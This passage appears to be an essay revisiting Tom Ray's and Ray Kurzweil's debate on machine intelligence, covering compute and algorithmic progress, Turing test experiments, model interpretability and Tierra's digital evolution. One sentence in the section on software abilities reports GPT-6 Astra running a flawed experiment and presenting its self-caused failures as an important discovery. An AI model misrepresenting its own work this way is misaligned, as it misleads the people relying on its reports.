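Ray had noticed that chips improve by adding components, without a matching increase in the complexity of the design. Neural networks grew in much the same way. A bigger model mostly has more and wider layers of the same few kinds, so engineers can make it a thousand times larger without writing a thousand times as much code. Kurzweil came closer to foreseeing this when he wrote in 2005 that human-level AI would need "a learning, chaotic, self-organizing system" and not billions of rules. But he expected the principles of that system to come from brain research. The basic idea of a neural network did, but engineers found most of the rest by trying things on computers.

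### What the software can do

Ray's doubt that people could build intelligent software is out of date. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can research a question online, analyse scientific data, build a website and test whether it works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. This is plainly intelligent performance across a wide range of tasks, though whether it is human-level is debatable.

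It is also uneven. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and marked the results by the standards it applies to its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models met 65% of the marking criteria on average in the October 2026 round. Any score under 100% meant that somebody still had to fix the work. The models did better on clearly defined jobs like coding than on jobs that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important discovery about those models. But Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model could usually do it acceptably in one try.

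A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the key findings. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

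These are failures of judgement, very different from the crashes Ray worried about. But they support his distinction between computing power and performance, since even two models with similar benchmark scores can differ by 17 points on real work.

### Hardware or method?

Better hardware made all this possible, but it accounts for less of the progress than Kurzweil's curves suggest. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a company can reach the same ability a year later with about a sixth of the computation. Over three years that compounds to a factor of 216, whereas Kurzweil's yearly doubling of computing power gives a factor of eight. Ray was right that the complexity of software doesn't follow Moore's law, but the efficiency of AI software has improved faster than Moore's law.

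Anthropic's figures support the same conclusion. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵. So in three years the computation used to train many leading models grew less than fivefold, while the models became far more capable. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from better algorithms.

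The word "most" allows for exceptions. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that the total includes reinforcement learning, but a commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models could still be above the threshold.

It is also hard to separate the contributions of hardware and method, because many new methods are worth using only at a large scale. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers. A technique might save 10% in a run of 10²⁰ operations and make a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. Without big computers, nobody would have had much reason to adopt it.

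Researchers need computers to find the methods in the first place, too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

With the same labour, ten times the computing power for experiments would make progress about 2.8 times as fast. This estimate comes from only one researcher's model, but it may explain why Kaplan can say that algorithms dominated and still call compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Kurzweil was right that cheap computing would lead to better software, though much of the effect came through experiments that his curves did not describe.

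Progress has also sped up when methods changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the previous two years. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that these methods caused the acceleration, but a sudden improvement in chips would be a poor explanation.

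### How Kurzweil's dates turned out

Kurzweil's hardware forecast was about three years too early, a good result for a prediction made in 1999. He estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected supercomputers to match it around 2010. The fastest machine at the end of that year, China's Tianhe-1A, reached about 2.6 × 10¹⁵, and its successor, Tianhe-2, passed 2 × 10¹⁶ in 2013.

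The $1,000 computer did worse. In 2020 Nvidia's RTX 3080 graphics card cost $699 and performed about 3 × 10¹³ standard operations per second, less than 1/600 of the speed Kurzweil expected. Its special circuits for neural networks narrowed the gap to a factor of roughly 200, but at lower precision. The million billion bits of memory that Kurzweil expected for $1,000 would have cost about $250,000 at 2023 prices of around $2 a gigabyte.

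By the lowest of the other brain estimates he mentioned, the 2020 graphics card met the forecast on time. But this would support Ray's argument more than Kurzweil's, because gamers would then have had brain-level computing power on their desks in 2020, when no software could make such a card perform like a person.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, checked the book's wider predictions with the help of volunteers. Their verdicts on the predictions for 2009 were split roughly evenly between right and wrong, which Armstrong thought was pretty good for ten-year forecasts. In his own 2010 review of 147 predictions from several books, Kurzweil had counted 86% as entirely or essentially correct.

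In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019. He divided Kurzweil's chapter into 105 statements and asked volunteers to rate how true each was of the world in 2019. Thirty-four people took part, 24 of whom rated every statement, and together they made 3,078 judgements. More than half were plain "false". The volunteers weren't a random sample, and because the list mixed household gadgets with machine intelligence, the overall result is weak evidence about any single forecast. Still, the results suggest that the extra decade of exponential growth made Kurzweil's predictions less accurate. His date for human-level performance, 2029, is still to come, and it looks far more plausible now than when the volunteers gave their ratings.

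Others continued the wider argument over forecasting AI from biology. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, based on reference points such as the brain's processing speed and the computation done over the whole of evolution. Her median date was about 2050. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, attacked the approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses is almost no guide to the amount AI will need, which depends on methods nobody has found yet. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that such estimates are more useful as a rough upper limit on the date. If even wasteful methods would become affordable this century, he argued,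 AI will probably arrive by then, and better methods can only bring it forward. Yudkowsky's objection resembles Ray's, but he drew the opposite conclusion and expected AI sooner than Cotra's median. The pace of algorithmic progress since then has favoured Yudkowsky on the date and is also compatible with Karnofsky's upper limit.

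## Would machine intelligence be unlike ours, and could it evolve?

Ray thought that even a computer as capable as a person would think in ways foreign to us, and he cared about this point more than any other in the chapter. His argument depends on treating computation and networks as a material with its own properties, which he called the digital medium, just as carbon chemistry is the medium for life.

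### The argument from the medium

One of Ray's digital equivalents of the filmed stage play was a virtual Tower Records shop, where visitors opened the door and found CDs on racks and an escalator to the next floor. Visitors don't need a door or an escalator when they can move from one point to another without crossing the space between. His counterexample was Amazon, an online shop designed without a virtual building. He saw copying a brain into a computer as taking the same approach to intelligence that the virtual Tower Records took to shopping.

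He then asked readers to imagine that we are all robots, with silicon brains and no knowledge of carbon-based life, even from fiction. One robot brings a flask of methane, ammonia, hydrogen, water and a few dissolved minerals, and asks whether anyone could build a computer from it. The engineers might suggest molecular switches or something like DNA, but never neurons, which are gigantic compared with the molecules in the flask and need a body, a blood supply and an ecosystem to feed them. Ray thought it is just as hard for us to guess what kind of mind would suit a computer.

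Ray had told this story before, with a different moral, in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (1995). In that version, the engineers ask why anyone would bother with carbon when silicon is so much better. Ray agreed with them. He called carbon chemistry "a lousy medium for information processing" and argued that if evolution could produce a human mind from carbon, it might do far more with computers. The 2002 version is more careful because it doesn't depend on which medium is better.

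The story supports the modest conclusion that we will probably overlook other kinds of advanced intelligence because we know only one. But Ray also wrote that AIs "must certainly be non-Turing", meaning unlike human intelligence. That follows only if the medium shapes a mind more than the information it learns from and the problems it has to solve do, and if the medium prevents engineers from building a humanlike mind even when they want to.

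Ray's robot example supports neither claim, because the robots have never seen a neuron, whereas we have billions of human minds to study and an enormous written record of what they produce. A computer is also less like the flask than Ray suggests. Chemistry fixes how the molecules react, while a programmer can choose almost any rules for a computer to follow. His examples from business and art also support his case less than they seem to. Amazon had no physical shop but sold the same CDs to the same customers, and film-makers who had discovered the close-up still told stories about people because their audiences were human.

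Kurzweil made a similar point about users in his reply, arguing that machines that work with people have to understand human language and knowledge. He also pointed out that Turing never treated failing the test as proof that a machine lacked intelligence. In the 1950 paper, Turing granted that a machine might think very differently from a person. He called this a very strong objection, and answered only that it need not worry us if a machine could play the game well. Ray had already accepted that Turing meant passing the test to be sufficient but not necessary for intelligence, so he and Kurzweil disagreed less about Turing than the chapter's title implies.

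The 1995 proposal gives a reason to doubt the strong claim. Ray doubted that programs evolving on a network would learn to recognise voices or images, because they would not normally encounter such information. Language models are trained on trillions of words of human writing, so by Ray's reasoning one might expect them to be humanlike in at least some ways, whatever they run on. Neither Ray nor Kurzweil discussed such systems in their exchange, but these systems are now the best test of Ray's claim.

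### Can people tell the difference?

In 1996 Ray imagined a machine intelligence spread across the internet that would find it exciting to scan a terabyte of data for foolish predictions. He thought it would be more alien than a visitor from another planet, who would probably at least be made of carbon, and that we would never mistake it for a human. He added that the Turing test should be able to distinguish even between people from different cultures.

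In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) reported the first convincing pass in the three-party form of the test, where an interrogator talks to a human and a machine at the same time. Interrogators had identified earlier language models more than 90% of the time. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 students and 158 paid online participants, who chatted by text for up to five minutes and then chose which partner was human. Interrogators who guessed at random would choose the machine as the human half the time.

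Some models received only brief instructions to pass as human, with background such as recent news. Others also received the persona of a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine in the 1,023 games analysed.

| System | Students | Online participants | Overall |
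|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The bottom two rows give good reason not to read the scores as a measure of intelligence. GPT-4o can write an essay or a working program and ELIZA can't, yet interrogators found them about equally easy to identify as machines. GPT-4.5 with the persona more than passed, since interrogators chose it over the real person nearly three times out of four.

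Turing's criterion doesn't specify five minutes. His figures of five minutes and 70% come from a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out. The published version of Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (May 2026) adds a replication with 15-minute conversations. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 alongside LLaMa. The 205 participants played 396 games and exchanged nearly three times as many messages per conversation as before, and GPT-5 became the third system to reach at least 50%.

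The persona matters for Ray's claim because people wrote it. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. A later experiment weakens that suggestion. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 a description of the test and had it write its own instructions for passing as human in Finnish with Finnish judges. They expected it to fail. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

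The judges scored 0.03 (right verdicts minus wrong ones, divided by the total), where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With so few judges, the 95% range is about −0.30 to 0.36, so they may have had some ability that the experiment was too small to detect. They did worst when they relied on language, because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human.

Segersven and Henttonen mention earlier research in which even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, found it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority. The judges and the details differed, so the results don't show that the model is better at passing as Finnish than they are. Still, the test can separate people by culture, as Ray said it should, and a machine passed it.

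Machines do worse in other settings. In a test among rock climbers, a language model could use the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Machines also have more trouble passing as human in speech. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that listeners took the best system for a human 38% of the time in English, compared with 87% for human speakers.

Kurzweil has bet on a much harder version of the Turing test. In 2002 he and Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, each staked $10,000 on whether a computer would pass it by 2029, with Kapor betting against. Under their rules, three judges each interview the computer and three humans for two hours each. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges' rankings must place it level with or above at least two of the real people. The bet remains open. None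 of these experiments meets its terms, though Kurzweil's chances look much better than they did in 2002.

In text conversations, then, Ray was wrong that we would never mistake a machine for a person. But the models pass partly because they don't show everything they can do. Some of Jones and Bergen's most accurate interrogators picked out the human because that person lacked knowledge that any AI should have.

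### Beneath the conversation

Ray treated two properties as one when he defined a Turing AI as having an intelligence "exactly like and indistinguishable from humans". A machine could be indistinguishable from a human in conversation and still work quite differently inside.

Anthropic researchers found an example in 2025, when they traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimates the size of the answer and another computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Combining the two gives 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had learned to add during training, and seems to have learned separately how to explain addition, from explanations people had written.

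This combination of human-sounding talk and a seemingly alien method is weaker support for Ray than it looks, because people do similar things. They also give confident but wrong accounts of how they reached an answer, and they combine a rough sense of quantity with memorised facts when they do sums in their heads. The method differs from the one in schoolbooks, but that doesn't show that it differs from a brain's.

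In 2025, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues compared an AI model with human brains. They recorded from electrodes in the brains of four epilepsy patients during about 100 hours of everyday conversation, and ran the same conversations through Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. Whisper represents each word as a long list of numbers. The team fitted a simple linear formula to predict brain activity from these numbers, and it also worked on conversations they had not used for the fitting. Numbers from the part of the model that handles speech best predicted activity in areas involved in hearing and speaking, while those from the part that handles words did better in areas associated with language. This shows that the model and the brain contain much of the same information, but not that they process it by the same steps.

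A more surprising similarity is in how the whole system is organised. According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and information becomes conscious when a shared workspace makes it available to all of them. Lindsey and colleagues found something analogous in Claude Sonnet 4.5, although nobody had designed or trained the model to have this structure. In a commentary on their paper, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say they think it appeared because it is useful for flexible planning.

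If so, a brain and a computer arrived at a similar arrangement because they had a similar problem to solve, which should not happen if Ray's strong claim is right. The matter is not settled, though.

 

Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the workspace theory, so they have an interest in finding it confirmed, and training on human writing may have contributed to the resemblance. Ray's argument is still better supported on mechanism than on behaviour. The models differ from brains in many details, including how they learn, but the evidence doesn't support his view that the difference must be fundamental.

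Ray lists among his publications a 2024 paper in *Neuron*, written with Danilo Bzdok and four others, on the uses of language models in neuroscience and biomedicine. It discusses the models as research tools, for example to summarise scattered literature or combine different kinds of data, so it is little evidence of whether he would still expect machine intelligence to be alien.

### A nature reserve for programs

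Instead of copying the brain, Ray wanted to let programs evolve in the digital medium, because evolution isn't guided by preconceptions about what a mind should look like. He proposed a reserve for them spread across the internet. Volunteers would run Tierra in the background on their computers, and its programs would use the spare processor time.

Ray wanted a network because Tierra's programs had mostly shrunk on a single machine, where nothing rewarded complexity. On a network, spare processor time varies by place and hour, and there is usually more of it at night. A program that could sense this might migrate around the planet to stay on the dark side. It would also have to compete with other programs doing the same, and Ray hoped that this competition would drive complexity further, as it does in a rainforest.

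Nobody would set the programs a task. Ray compared this to silk. If silk moths had never existed, a breeder could not have produced silk from some other animal, even with a complete description of it. People found the moth first and then a use for it. In the reserve, "digital naturalists" would look for programs that did something interesting, then capture, breed and neuter them before sale. Ray had in mind fuzzy jobs, where an owner can judge the result without understanding the code, as one can with a guard dog. He didn't expect the programs to do accounting, which has to be exact.

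The programs could not escape onto the volunteers' machines because they ran only on Tierra's simulated computer. According to the *Network Tierra FAQ*, if a program tried to move to an address outside the Tierra network, the system would send it to the participating machine with the closest matching address.

Ray and his colleagues tested the idea in 1996 and 1997 on about 140 machines in Japan, the United States and Europe. They started with a program that had two types of "cell", which ran at the same time but executed different code. One type copied the program, while the other compared conditions on different machines and recommended where to send the copies. The researchers wanted to know whether this division of labour would survive and whether evolution would add to it.

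At first, faults in the software made the sensory cells useless, and evolution usually eliminated them within a day in favour of simpler programs that moved at random. After the researchers fixed the faults, the sensory cells persisted. Ray (1998) also reported that some genes had been duplicated and that the two copies had gradually taken on different functions, which biologists consider an important way for complex genomes to evolve. The main success came two years later. Ray reports in *Evolution of Complexity* that the sensory work had split between two groups of cells, raising the number of cell types from two to three.

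That is a real increase in complexity that nobody designed, but it is far from a mind. Evolution had divided up a job that the researchers had written into the first program, and the permanent public reserve never came about.

### Four orders of magnitude or ten?

In *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation* (1998), Ray allowed that the digital medium might be a poorer one that could never support evolution as rich as life's. In the 2002 chapter he wrote that evolved programs had never held more than several thousand bits of genetic information. He would count it a spectacular success if the potential of digital evolution came within several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of organic evolution's, but the idea would "lose its luster" if it fell ten orders short.

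Kurzweil replied that the gap in bits was only four or five orders. His figure of 23 million bytes for the compressed human genome is about 1.84 × 10⁸ bits. Taking "several thousand" as 5,000:

1.84 × 10⁸ ÷ 5,000 ≈ 3.7 × 10⁴,

or about 4.6 orders of magnitude. With the uncompressed genome of 6 × 10⁹ bits, the gap is about six orders. Ray's figure for the programs is reasonable too. The genome of the program that started the network experiment was 320 bytes long, according to *The Network Ancestor*, which makes 2,560 bits.

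So Kurzweil's arithmetic is right, but he compared the lengths of two genomes, whereas Ray was asking how much evolution could eventually achieve in each medium. Ray never gave a unit for this potential, but he can't have meant length. In 1995 he guessed that the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main groups of animals appeared, had raised complexity by eight orders of magnitude. If a single-celled ancestor had a genome of only a million bits, the same increase in length would produce a genome of 10¹⁴ bits, more than ten thousand times as long as ours.

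It is also easy to make a program longer. Fifteen doublings would nearly close Kurzweil's gap, and a programmer could add that much length at once by padding a program with random bytes. The University of Delaware's Messenger reported that Tierra once produced a program of over 23,000 instructions. At five bits per instruction, that is about 115,000 bits, far above Ray's supposed maximum, but the larger programs gained nothing from the extra length and soon died out. Ray's ten orders of magnitude are no better supported than Kurzweil's optimism, since Ray offered the number as a possibility and said there was no evidence either way.

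### Digital evolution since 2002

Richard Lenski and colleagues published one of the best experiments the year after the chapter came out. They used Avida, a system descended from Tierra, and gave programs extra processor time for carrying out logical operations. The hardest operation checked whether pairs of bits were equal. Programs evolved it in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations were also rewarded, but in none of 50 when it was the only one rewarded. Evolution could build something complicated if the intermediate steps were useful, but in this experiment people had chosen the rewards.

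In 2024 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google ran an experiment without a hand-written ancestor like Tierra's. They started with about 131,000 strings of 64 random bytes, then repeatedly joined two, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and separated them again. In about 40% of runs, self-copying programs appeared and took over within 16,000 rounds. Andrew Pargellis had already seen such programs arise spontaneously in a variant of Tierra in the 1990s, but the Google experiment shows that this can also happen in quite different simple languages. Because the programs were 512 bits long, the experiment is evidence about how digital evolution can begin, but it provides little evidence about how much complexity evolution can produce.

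The most useful results have come from a very different method. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, keeps a collection of programs, uses language models to generate changes to the better ones, runs the new versions and scores them automatically. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969 requires. It also improved the scheduling of Google's data centres, recovering on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

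AlphaEvolve uses variation and selection, but people decide in advance what counts as success, which Ray wanted to avoid. The variations also come from models trained on code that people wrote, rather than from blind mutation, so the search starts with the human preconceptions that Ray hoped evolution would do without.
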